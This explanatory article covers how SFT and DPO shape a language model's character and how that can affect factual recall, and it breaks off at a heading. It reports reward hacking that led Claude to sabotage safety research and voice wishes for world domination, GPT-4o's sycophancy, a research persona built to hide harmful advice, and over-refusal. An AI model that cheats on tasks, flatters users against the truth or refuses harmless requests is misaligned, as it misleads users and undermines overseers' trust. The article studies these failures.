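# Shaping a language model's character with DPO and supervised fine-tuning, and what it does to factual knowledge

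## What is a model's character, and how is its factual knowledge measured?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies build chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude on these models. Model character is the tone, temperament, values and habits of response that an assistant shows consistently across conversations. A one-off request for a different voice doesn't change it. *Crafting Model Character and Products*, Lambert's chapter in a textbook on training models from human feedback, gives the example of asking for a work email in the voice of a burnt-out employee, which affects that email but not the character the assistant starts with in the next conversation.

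To change a model's character, developers usually train it further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it trains on pairs of responses and learns to favour the better one in each pair. Both methods can change a model's tone, but in several cases models also answered factual questions less accurately after such training. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is the new character, the training data or further training of any kind. Most of the controlled evidence comes from open models (whose weights anyone can download) with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Applying these results to the much stronger assistants of late 2026 involves some guesswork.

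### From text predictor to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the model an enormous quantity of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The model learns facts as a by-product, because to continue "The capital of Burkina Faso is" correctly, it has to assign a high probability to "Ouagadougou". It stores these facts in the same weights that produce its grammar and tone, rather than in a separate table, so retraining its tone could also affect its factual knowledge.

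A language model that has only been pretrained makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as a quiz page would. But a developer can format the text as a dialogue between a "User" and an "Assistant" and have the model write the Assistant's lines. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* proposes that predicting human text well requires simulating the people and fictional characters in it, and that the Assistant is another simulated character. On this view, an assistant has a character even if nobody designed one. Post-training, which covers all training after pretraining, makes that character more knowledgeable and helpful, but the Assistant is still a simulated character.

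The best support for the theory comes from an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks. Claude also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When the training prompts explicitly asked for the cheating, the desire for world domination went away. The proposed explanation is that each training response is evidence about the sort of character who would write it, and the model takes on that character's other traits along with the behaviour. Anthropic is confident that this explains an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure that it is a complete explanation or that it will still hold after much longer post-training. If the theory is right, training a model to be warm could also make it less willing to contradict users, because the warm people in the pretraining text may be reluctant to contradict a friend.

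### What developers have disclosed

Anthropic added a character training stage with Claude 3, and *Claude’s Character* (2024) describes the method. Researchers wrote a list of traits in the first person, such as "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear". Claude generated user messages relevant to a trait, wrote several responses to each message based on the traits, and ranked the responses by how well they matched the traits. Anthropic then trained a preference model (a model that scores responses) on the rankings and used it to teach Claude the traits. The data included no human feedback, but researchers closely checked how each trait changed Claude's behaviour.

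Practice has changed since then. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long constitution for Claude, which describes in prose the character it wants Claude to have and why. Claude uses this document to generate training data: texts that explain the constitution, conversations where it matters, responses in line with it, and rankings of responses. In May, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) described a combination of three training steps. The first is synthetic document fine-tuning, or training on generated articles and stories instead of chats. The second is SFT on carefully written responses. The third is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

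OpenAI has published a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave, and Microsoft followed with a code of conduct in September 2026. Models fall short of the intentions in such documents. According to Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026), researchers split Claude's constitution into 205 rules and found that newer models broke far fewer than older ones, but that Claude still occasionally used fabricated data. An Anthropic staff member quoted in Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) would not claim that Claude follows the constitution every time.

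Outsiders mainly lack measurements of character training's side effects. Lambert judges that, as of mid-2026, the public literature has barely explored character training and that its core trade-offs remain unknown. A loss of factual accuracy would be one such trade-off.

### Ways to change a character, cheapest first

1. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the developer places ahead of every conversation. It changes no weights, and rewriting it takes minutes.
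2. Examples in the prompt show the model a few exchanges in the desired manner. They make every request longer, and so slightly dearer.
3. Activation steering adds a direction to the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes for each token) while it runs, to strengthen or weaken a trait. Developers find the direction by averaging the activations over responses that show the trait and subtracting the average over responses that suppress it.
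4. SFT or DPO with LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The developer now needs a dataset, a training run and a round of testing.
5. Full fine-tuning applies the same two methods to all the weights. It takes much more memory, and the developer can undo it only by going back to a saved copy.
6. Changes to earlier training reach back before the chat stage, for instance with synthetic documents. They require a base model and a repeat of the post-training that follows.

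Steering's place in the middle of this order is debatable. Lambert's lecture *An Introduction to Character Training* ranks prompting, steering and training by increasing effort and effect, and describes prompting as surprisingly powerful but unstable. But *Opening the black box of character training* (Lambert, 2025), an essay about a project to reproduce the method in public, reports that training was much easier to implement than steering. The same may well be true for a team that already has a fine-tuning pipeline running. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model don't normally have.

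Vendors recommend steps 4 and 5 for adjusting tone. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) recommends SFT for customising tone and bringing out knowledge the model already has, and DPO for subjective qualities such as politeness. It advises against using SFT to add new knowledge and suggests letting the model look things up instead. The guide recommends thousands to tens of thousands of preference pairs, although its own demonstration, a consistently cheerful support agent, uses only 500.

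### A personality update that went wrong

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, partly to improve its default personality, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them even when this made its answers less accurate. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night staff changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version's weights, which took about 24 hours.

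The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. The standard evaluations looked good before launch, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update based on the evaluation and trial results.

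Because so much changed at once, the result can't be attributed to one training method, and it isn't evidence against DPO in particular. A later case isolates the effect better. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to the reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which scored creature metaphors highly. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. OpenAI also found that, over training, the habit grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it, so a trait trained for one setting had spread to others. Both investigations make unplanned damage to factual knowledge plausible, but neither measures it.

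### Having a fact and stating it

Factual recall means answering a factual question from what the model learned in training, without looking it up. A wrong answer can have three causes, and much of the argument over character training is about which one is responsible.

Suppose a user asks a model when the Suez Canal opened (1869). The model may lack the fact, because the date was rare in its training text or because later training overwrote it. Or it may have the fact but give 1869 only when the question is worded a certain way, and otherwise give the wrong year or a vague paragraph about Egyptian history. A third possibility is sycophancy, where the model has the fact and answers 1869 to anyone who offers no opinion, but agrees with a user who writes "I'm fairly sure it was 1879".

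Researchers detect sycophancy by asking the same question with and without the user's stated belief. They detect a failure of production by rephrasing the question, sampling many answers or offering a list of options, and checking whether the right answer appears. If it never does, they can infer that the model lacks the fact, but they can't prove it, because a better prompt might still elicit the answer. A developer may be able to fix sycophancy or a failure of production by changing the prompt, but restoring a lost fact requires retraining or a reference source.

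### Four tests and why they disagree

This research often uses four public question sets. TriviaQA, from 2017, comes closest of the four to testing plain factual recall. It contains about 95,000 questions written by trivia enthusiasts. It began as a reading test with supporting documents, but researchers now often withhold the documents so that the model has to answer from memory in its own words. A script then compares the answer with a list of accepted ones.

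TruthfulQA has 817 questions for which a popular misconception suggests a wrong answer, such as what happens to someone who swallows watermelon seeds (nothing much). It tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, so a knowledgeable model can still score badly. It has free-text and multiple-choice versions. The free-text version counts a non-committal reply as truthful and scores informativeness separately, so giving a model a more cautious character can raise its truthfulness score without adding to its knowledge.

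MMLU consists of nearly 16,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and many require reasoning as well as memory. MedQA's questions come from medical licensing exams. In its English portion, the model typically reads a description of a patient and chooses the diagnosis or the next step from four or five options. The strongest current models score close to the highest achievable score on both, so these tests are most informative for smaller models.

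Scores on open-ended and multiple-choice tests can change by different amounts for several reasons, the simplest of which is guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, its multiple-choice score is k + (1 − k)/4. If k falls from 60% to 50%, the open-ended score falls by the full ten points, while the multiple-choice score falls from 70% to 62.5%. The options also help the model recall answers, since recognising a date such as 1869 in a list is easier than producing it, and a model with partial knowledge can often rule out the wrong choices.

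The scoring method can also distort results. Many multiple-choice set-ups compare the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D instead of having it write a reply, so a new habit of rambling or flattering is unlikely to show up in the score. Others search a written reply for a letter, and a model trained to be chatty can then lose marks on facts it has learned. Open-ended scoring has the same weakness when a script accepts only exact matches, because it marks the right name wrong if the reply also contains pleasantries.

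The choice of test can affect how much better one training method looks than another. Kutasov and colleagues taught models the content of Claude's constitution using either documents or the same material rewritten as chats. The documents produced clearly better results on tests of factual recall and hallucination (the invention of false information). The gap was much smaller on open-ended questions, which depended more on behaviour. The researchers suspect that chats full of unfamiliar claims may teach a model that the Assistant makes things up, which would lower its accuracy without removing any of its knowledge.

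A drop in a model's TriviaQA score alongside a steady MMLU score is therefore ambiguous. The model may have trouble producing facts it still holds, it may have lost rare facts that MMLU doesn't test, or the scoring script may be failing to recognize correct answers written in the model's new style. Reading a sample of the raw answers quickly shows whether the scoring script is at fault. Distinguishing between the other two explanations requires the rephrasing and resampling described above.

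## How do supervised fine-tuning and DPO change a model?

Both methods change the probabilities that a model assigns to whole responses. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. This product is very small for anything longer than a few words, so researchers work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. If a model gives each token of a 20-token response a probability of 13.5%, the response's log-probability is about −40. A log-probability closer to zero means a more likely response, and a difference of 1 means that one response is about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

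A loss function turns these log-probabilities into a single number, and training adjusts the weights to reduce that number. SFT and DPO use different loss functions, but neither separates a model's tone from its knowledge, so their effect on factual knowledge depends on what the training responses contain and how the changes spread through the weights.

### SFT copies the whole example

Let x be the prompt, y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on the tokens of the example response, and π the probability under the model in training. The SFT loss is

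SFT loss = −[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

where the vertical bar means "given". Pretraining applies the same formula to all of its text. In SFT, developers normally count only the response, as Meta did for its Llama 3 models according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), so the model learns to write the answers and not the questions.

Lowering this loss means raising the probability of the tokens in the response. The lower a token's current probability, the stronger the push, so a token at 2% gets a strong push and one at 99% gets almost none. Suppose a developer wants a warmer assistant and writes this example: "Great question! The Suez Canal opened in 1896, and it's been busy ever since." The loss applies equally to the opening compliment, the contraction, the length of the answer and the date, which should be 1869. If the model previously gave 1869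 a high probability, the wrong date may well be the least likely part of the response and so get the strongest push.

Models pick up stylistic habits from their training data in the same way. Meta's team noticed too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in its early data, and removed or rebalanced the examples that contained them.

SFT also affects responses that aren't in the training data. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trained open models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts with good responses. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability of other possible responses to 500 of those prompts. The trained responses steadily became more likely. Rephrasings and worse responses that the models never saw became slightly more likely at first, because they resembled the trained text. Their probability then fell, since probabilities must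 sum to one and the trained responses took a growing share. The probability of random strings of words fell from the start.

Throughout training, the model kept becoming more likely to answer one training prompt with the good response to another, although it was never trained on that pairing. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain some hallucinations, because a model asked one question may use phrases or facts it learned as the answer to another. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes errors consistent with this explanation. Fine-tuned models borrowed material from training examples on related subjects, in one case the northern lights, and sometimes gave false answers although the base model had the correct knowledge.

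### From a reward to the DPO loss

SFT trains a model only on examples of what to write, while DPO also teaches it what not to write, using the rejected response in each preference pair. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived the method from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which needs a separate reward model to score the responses. DPO is meant to achieve the same result with a single loss function and no reward model.

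The derivation starts from an assumption about how people choose. Suppose that each response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and that the chance of someone preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Write y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one. Then

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank chess players and sports teams.

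The next ingredient is the goal of training. The developer wants responses with a high reward, but doesn't want the model to drift far from its starting point, because the reward is only reliable for the kind of text that people have compared. So the goal is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before DPO. The KL divergence measures how much the new model's output probabilities differ from the reference model's. It is the average of log(π/π₀) over responses that the new model writes. β (beta) sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

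This problem has an exact solution, which is the reason DPO works:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities for that prompt sum to one. With beta at 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies a response's odds against a rival by about 2.7, and an advantage of 1 multiplies them by about 22,000. Calculating Z(x) is impractical because it requires summing over every possible response.

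Rafailov and colleagues avoid this problem by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Apart from the last term, the reward is now a log-ratio, meaning the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training, multiplied by beta. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so they have the same Z(x), and it disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of the human's choice in terms of two language models. Training then makes the observed choices as probable as possible by minimising

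DPO loss = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x))])

The expression inside σ( ) is the margin. It is how much more the log-probability of the chosen response has risen than that of the rejected one, multiplied by beta. The margin is also positive when both have fallen, if the chosen response has fallen less.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained by the usual reinforcement learning algorithm.

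### What beta and the reference model do

At the start of training the two models are identical, so every margin is zero. The push from each pair is proportional to σ(−margin), which falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.27 at 1 and below 0.01 at 5. A simpler version without this weighting could make a model's output degenerate.

Beta determines how much the probabilities have to change before the push fades. To produce a margin of 1, the two log-ratios must differ by 10 when beta is 0.1, but only by 2 when beta is 0.5. A higher beta therefore keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour. OpenAI's fine-tuning platform, which the company is winding down, accepts values from 0 to 2. Its guide, *Direct preference optimization*, describes low values as more aggressive and uses 0.1 in its code example, the same value as Llama 3.

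The reference model normally comes from an earlier round of SFT, according to Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. If no such model exists, Rafailov and colleagues recommend making one by running SFT on the chosen responses. OpenAI's guide also advises SFT before DPO. Running SFT first reduces the distribution shift between the text in the pairs and the text the reference model would write.

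The KL divergence in the original objective covers everything the new model might write. The DPO loss compares the new model with the reference model only on the stored responses, and only through the difference between two log-ratios. In theory, both objectives have the same ideal solution, but a finite training run on a few thousand pairs may not reach it.

### A worked example

Take one preference pair with beta at 0.1 and these log-probabilities:

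| | Reference model | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −40 | −42 | −2 |
| Rejected response | −38 | −50 | −12 |

The margin is 0.1 × [(−2) − (−12)] = 1.0. The loss fell from −log σ(0) = 0.693 before training to −log σ(1) = 0.313 afterwards, so training went well by DPO's standard. The rejected response was more likely than the chosen one under the reference model, but the chosen response is more likely under the trained model.

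Yet the chosen response is now about 7 times less likely than it was. The margin increased because the rejected response became about 160,000 times less likely. If training had instead raised the chosen response's log-probability from −40 to −30 and left the rejected response's unchanged, the margin and the loss would have been the same.

Training tends to lower probabilities rather than raise them, partly because a log-probability can't rise above zero but can fall without limit. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that driving the rejected response's probability towards zero is enough to minimise the loss, whatever happens to the chosen response's probability. The logarithm also magnifies changes to small probabilities, so the rejected response can come to dominate training.

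Real training runs show the same pattern. In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the probability a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gave to chosen responses rose slowly at first and then fell, while the probability of rejected responses fell throughout. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that both probabilities can fall in a small Pythia model, even as the gap between them widens.

### Likelihood displacement

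The average log-probability of the chosen responses can fall even as the preference loss goes down, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. A response with a log-probability of −40 is only one of a vast number of possible wordings, so the user loses nothing if equally good wordings become more likely in its place. Razin and colleagues call this case benign, and they call displacement catastrophic when the probability moves to much worse responses, such as ones with the opposite meaning.

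To find out where the probability goes, they trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to say in one word whether they agreed with a statement, first by SFT on the preferred word and then by DPO on one prompt. In every setting they report, the preferred word lost at least 21 percentage points at some stage of training. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 85% to 1% and that of "Yes" rose. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", probability shifted to "Maybe", "No" and "Never". When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to its opposite, "No", the probability of "Yes" still fell sharply, but it shifted to harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes".

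They explain this by the way a model represents words. Each token has a vector, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. When the chosen and rejected responses are single words, DPO favours tokens that lie in the direction of the chosen vector minus the rejected vector. If the two words are near-synonyms, subtracting their vectors removes most of their common meaning, and the remaining direction can point to something unrelated or opposite.

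The same thing happened in a more realistic test. The researchers wanted to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests, so they had it write two responses to each request and trained it to prefer refusals. But for more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

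DPO may not always have such effects. Razin and colleagues note that it often improves general instruction-following and benchmark scores, which suggests that the displacement is often benign. The risk probably depends on how many acceptable answers a prompt has. A friendly greeting has thousands of good wordings, but a question about a date has one right answer and many plausible wrong ones, so any probability the right answer loses is more likely to go to a false one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this argument for mathematics and reasoning, where several earlier studies found that DPO tends to lower performance. None of these experiments directly measured the effect on factual recall.

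### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland looked for the missing probability differently, by tracking many kinds of response during DPO. They found that all of them became less likely, including rephrasings of the chosen responses, so the drop in probability in these runs wasn't limited to one exact wording. They attribute it to the squeezing effect, which comes from how a model turns its internal scores into probabilities.

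A model with a four-word vocabulary might assign the words probabilities of 80%, 15%, 4% and 1%. Suppose training pushes down the 1% word. Under the standard formula (softmax), one step lowers that word's score and raises each other word's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely word's score rises most. After one large step, the probabilities are about 89%, 8.7%, 2.1% and 0.2%. The top word gained nine percentage points, mostly from the two middle words, because the rejected word had only one point to lose.

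Pushing down the 80% word instead gives about 74%, 20%, 4.7% and 1.1%, so every other word becomes more likely. The damage comes from pushing down text that was already improbable. Training is more likely to do this with off-model data (responses written by a different model or by people) than with on-model data (responses written by the model being trained).

To check the prediction, Ren and Sutherland measured the log-probability of the text formed by taking the model's most likely token at each position. It rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data) of DPO, faster than the log-probability of the chosen responses had risen during SFT. The most likely tokens don't necessarily make a good response, and a model that concentrates on them may start repeating itself. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, extends the analysis to reinforcement learning and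 attributes the effect to badly applied downward pushes.

Ren and Sutherland consider their conclusions consistent with those of Razin and colleagues, but squeezing can't explain everything. In the single-word tests, the preferred word was already the most likely, so squeezing alone should have raised its probability further. Its probability fell because training also changes the model's internal representations, which makes the probabilities of words with similar vectors rise or fall together. The proof of the squeezing effect covers a simpler model in which this can't happen. It is probably best to assume that both mechanisms operate, in proportions that depend on the data.

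Lowering the probability of rejected responses can also be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates this part of DPO from the part that raises the probability of preferred responses, and finds that the raising part accounts for most of DPO's effect on prompts like those in training. The lowering part affects how the model responds to unfamiliar prompts later in training, and may help explain why DPO generalises better than SFT.

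### Keeping the chosen response likely

A common remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss:

total loss = DPO loss + α × [−log π(y⁺ | x)]

The margin can grow because the chosen response becomes more likely, or because both responses become less likely and the rejected one falls faster. The extra term distinguishes these cases because it increases whenever the chosen response becomes less likely. In the worked example, with α at 0.2, the term rises from 8.0 to 8.4. This increase of 0.4 slightly exceeds the 0.38 drop in the DPO loss, so the total loss rises and training has to lower it some other way. The result depends on whether developers average the term over the response's tokens. With 20 tokens, averaging reduces the increase to 0.02, so the total loss still falls.

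Meta gave the log-likelihood term a weight of 0.2 for Llama 3, to preserve formatting and keep the log-probabilities of chosen responses from falling. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), on a Chinese model family, reports the same weight and calls the term crucial for performance. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), on a model trained to grade other models' answers, reports a weight of 1, with the term applied only to chosen responses to avoid making poor ones more likely.

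Ren and Sutherland tried nearly the opposite, running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO so that the rejected ones would no longer be improbable when DPO began pushing them down. This weakened the squeezing effect. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one prepared in the usual way, winning about 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

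In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on preference pairs about company filings, with an added SFT term weighted at 0.5 and log-probabilities averaged per token. The chosen responses stayed almost exactly as likely as before, and more than 96% of the margin came from making the rejected ones less likely. The SFT term apparently kept the likelihood of the chosen responses steady, though Yuan didn't run the experiment without it. Some of the model's other abilities still got worse.

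The choice of pairs can matter more than the loss function. In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the most distinct responses raised refusals more. Meta also discarded pairs with similar responses. Another option is to replace the KL penalty. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proves that resisting displacement requires a penalty that isn't at its lowest when a response has become less likely than before. The KL penalty doesn't meet this condition. The paper's alternative, SquaredPO, reduced displacement in tests, although a penalty that meets the condition isn't guaranteed to do so.

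For character training, the SFT term has a drawback: it teaches the incidental content of the chosen response along with the tone.

### What the two responses have in common

Without that extra term, a model trained with DPO learns little from whatever the chosen and rejected responses share. A response's gradient is the list of adjustments, one per weight, that would raise its log-probability fastest. SFT moves the weights along the example response's gradient. DPO moves them along the chosen response's gradient minus the rejected response's gradient, so whatever the two gradients have in common cancels.

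If the two responses start with the same text, that text cancels exactly. Suppose both begin "The Suez Canal opened in 1869." The chosen response continues "Happy to tell you more!" and the rejected one continues "Next question." Each token in the shared sentence follows the same words in both responses, so the model gives it the same probability in both, and it contributes nothing to the margin. If the shared sentence gave the wrong date, DPO would apply no direct pressure to learn it, whereas SFT on the chosen response would teach it.

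After the first word where the two responses differ, the preceding text is no longer the same, so the cancelling is only approximate. Meta had this problem with the special tokens that mark the end of a message. These tokens appear in both responses but follow different text, so DPO pushes the same token's probability up in one context and down in the other. Llama models in training began to repeat themselves at the end of a reply or to stop abruptly. Meta suspected that this conflict was the cause and excluded the tokens from the DPO loss, as did TeleChat2's developers.

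This makes DPO look well suited to changing a model's manner without changing its facts, provided that the two responses in each pair contain the same facts, but in many pairs they don't. Yuan's dataset included 447 pairs intended to teach a fuller style, but the rejected responses were shorter and had lost their numbers, dates and section references, so training on those pairs affects factual content as well as style. Similarly, if the warm responses in a character dataset are vaguer than the cold ones, DPO will teach vagueness along with warmth. Even when the facts match and cancel out of the loss, training can still affect them if the change in tone disturbs the same weights.

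Too much overlap causes a further problem, which Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call gradient entanglement. After one small DPO step, the changes in log-probability are proportional to

chosen: |g⁺|² − g⁺·g⁻  
rejected: g⁺·g⁻ − |g⁻|²

where g⁺ and g⁻ are the two gradients, |g|² is a gradient's squared length and g⁺·g⁻ measures their overlap. Take squared lengths of 4 and 9 and an overlap of 5. The chosen response changes by 4 − 5 = −1 and the rejected one by 5 − 9 = −4. Both fall, but the margin grows by 3. The chosen response rises only if the overlap is smaller than its own squared length. The researchers often found the rejected response's gradient to be the longer one, which favours a joint decline. With the lengths reversed, both responses can become likelier, which is a problem when the aim is to stop a model from producing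 the rejected one.

In their theoretical analysis, the overlap increases as the two responses share more tokens. But Razin and colleagues found that the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement, while a measure based on the model's internal representations did. So a developer can't reliably identify risky pairs by comparing their wording.

### Why a change spreads to other prompts

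A model uses the same weights for every prompt. An update that makes it warmer when a user describes a bad day also changes the calculation it performs when someone asks about the Suez Canal. Ren and Sutherland break this influence down into three factors. To a close approximation, one training step on prompt A changes the log-probabilities on prompt B by

−(step size) × 𝒜 × 𝒦 × 𝒢

𝒢 is the gap between the model's prediction and the training target on prompt A. 𝒦 measures how similarly the model treats the two prompts and their responses, by comparing their gradients. 𝒜 depends on the model's current prediction for B and keeps its probabilities summing to one. If 𝒦 is close to zero, training on A barely changes the prediction for B. Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a small network that reads handwritten digits. Training it on an image of a 4 also raises the probability it gives to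 "4" when shown a 9, because the two digits look alike, but has little effect on its predictions for digits that look different.

With language models, it is harder to guess which responses count as similar. Ren and Sutherland found that all the ChatGPT-written responses in their tests strongly influenced one another, however different their meanings. They suggest that the phrases a model uses often act as a kind of fingerprint. Developers often use another model to write the examples for character training, so training on a few hundred of its responses about feelings could make that model's style more likely on every subject. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same formula to over-refusal, in which safety training makes a model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. It concentrates on the first token of the reply, because the later tokens depend heavily on it. If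 training makes a model open with sympathy or praise, that could affect the rest of the answer in the same way.

Training fewer weights doesn't prevent this. Yuan used LoRA, which trained added matrices amounting to 0.034% of the model's parameters, and then tested three tasks involving company filings, with 160 questions each and eight training runs. Accuracy at extracting details from a passage barely changed (−0.55 points), while accuracy at writing structured commands fell by 3.5 points and accuracy at assigning each query one of five short labels fell by 30. The preference pairs contained neither extraction nor labelling, so a lack of training examples can't explain the difference between those two tasks. Most of the chosen responses were long pieces of analysis, and Yuan suggests that tasks whose format is furthest from that style suffer most, but three tasks are too few to establish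 this. Some of the apparent damage also came from overly strict scoring. Midway through training, extraction accuracy seemed to have dropped to 62%, but it was 99% once the script accepted "1" as well as "Item 1".

The DPO loss compares the new model with the reference model only on prompts in the dataset, so the reference model doesn't safeguard against drift on other prompts. If a developer trains on emotional conversations, for example, the loss won't show whether answers about history have gotten worse. Experiments would need to measure both this drift and forgetting to show how they are related.

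## How is a whole character trained, and does it hold?

A character has to carry over to questions that no preference pair covers. A developer therefore needs a way to turn a description of the character into thousands of varied examples, and a way to check whether the model has learned anything beyond them. Companies have published only outlines of their methods. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) describes the first complete public method and comes with code, data and trained models.

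### From ten sentences to a persona

Maiya and colleagues worked with three small open models that were already chat assistants: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B ("8B" means 8 billion parameters). They trained each model into 11 characters, which they call personas. Nine of these are sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic and loving. The "flourishing" persona tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first, and the "misaligned" persona hides harmful advice behind a helpful manner.

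Each persona starts from a constitution of about ten handwritten statements in the first person. The constitution for the humorous persona includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". The researchers refined the statements after seeing how early models turned out. These lists resemble the traits Anthropic wrote for Claude 3 more than the long document Anthropic uses now.

The next step turns the constitution into preference pairs. The teacher is a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air. Its system prompt contains the constitution and an instruction to express the traits without mentioning them. GLM reasons before it answers, so the researchers also write the opening words of its reasoning to steer it towards thinking about its traits. The teacher's answer becomes the chosen response. The student (the small model in training) answers the same question with no instructions, and its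 answer becomes the rejected response. Some of the questions come from LIMA, a general-purpose dataset. Others are meant to bring out the persona. People wrote several of these for each statement, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model used them to write many more.

The training data leave out the teacher's system prompt and reasoning, so DPO pushes the student to answer without a system prompt the way the teacher answers with one. Researchers call this distillation. Beta is 0.1, and the loss also includes an SFT term on the chosen responses, weighted at 0.1, and an additional per-token KL penalty. Training uses LoRA, with about 6 million tokens for each combination of model and persona.

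The rejected responses come from the model being trained, which makes them safer to train against, according to Ren and Sutherland's analysis. But the chosen responses come from a different, larger model, so the two answers in a pair can differ in facts, length and phrasing as well as tone. For the misaligned persona, the constitution led to the factual differences, and many of the teacher's answers to LIMA's questions were subtly incorrect.

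In the last step, the DPO-trained model writes its own training data, and the researchers train it on that data with SFT. The model writes 10,000 self-reflections by answering ten questions about itself 1,000 times each. For one question it writes a Wikipedia-style biography, and for another a letter to an earlier version of itself. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. In half of them the prompt gives the copies complete freedom, and in the other half it invites them to reflect on who they are. The constitution is in the system prompt while the model writes, and the researchers remove it before training.

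This stage adds about 8 million tokens of on-model data to fill in details of the character that are missing from the constitution. The nonchalant Llama, for instance, generated the detail that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The conversations were much more varied in wording than the self-reflections, and Maiya and colleagues found that this reduced model collapse, the loss of variety that can occur when a model trains on its own output.

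A request for a haiku illustrates the difference that the last step, introspective SFT, can make. The original Llama wrote about snow, moonlight or similar themes nearly every time. The humorous persona still wrote about snowflakes after DPO, but after the introspective SFT it compared its thoughts to popcorn. This is one example, but tests on hundreds of prompts suggest the same effect.

### Which traits does the model choose?

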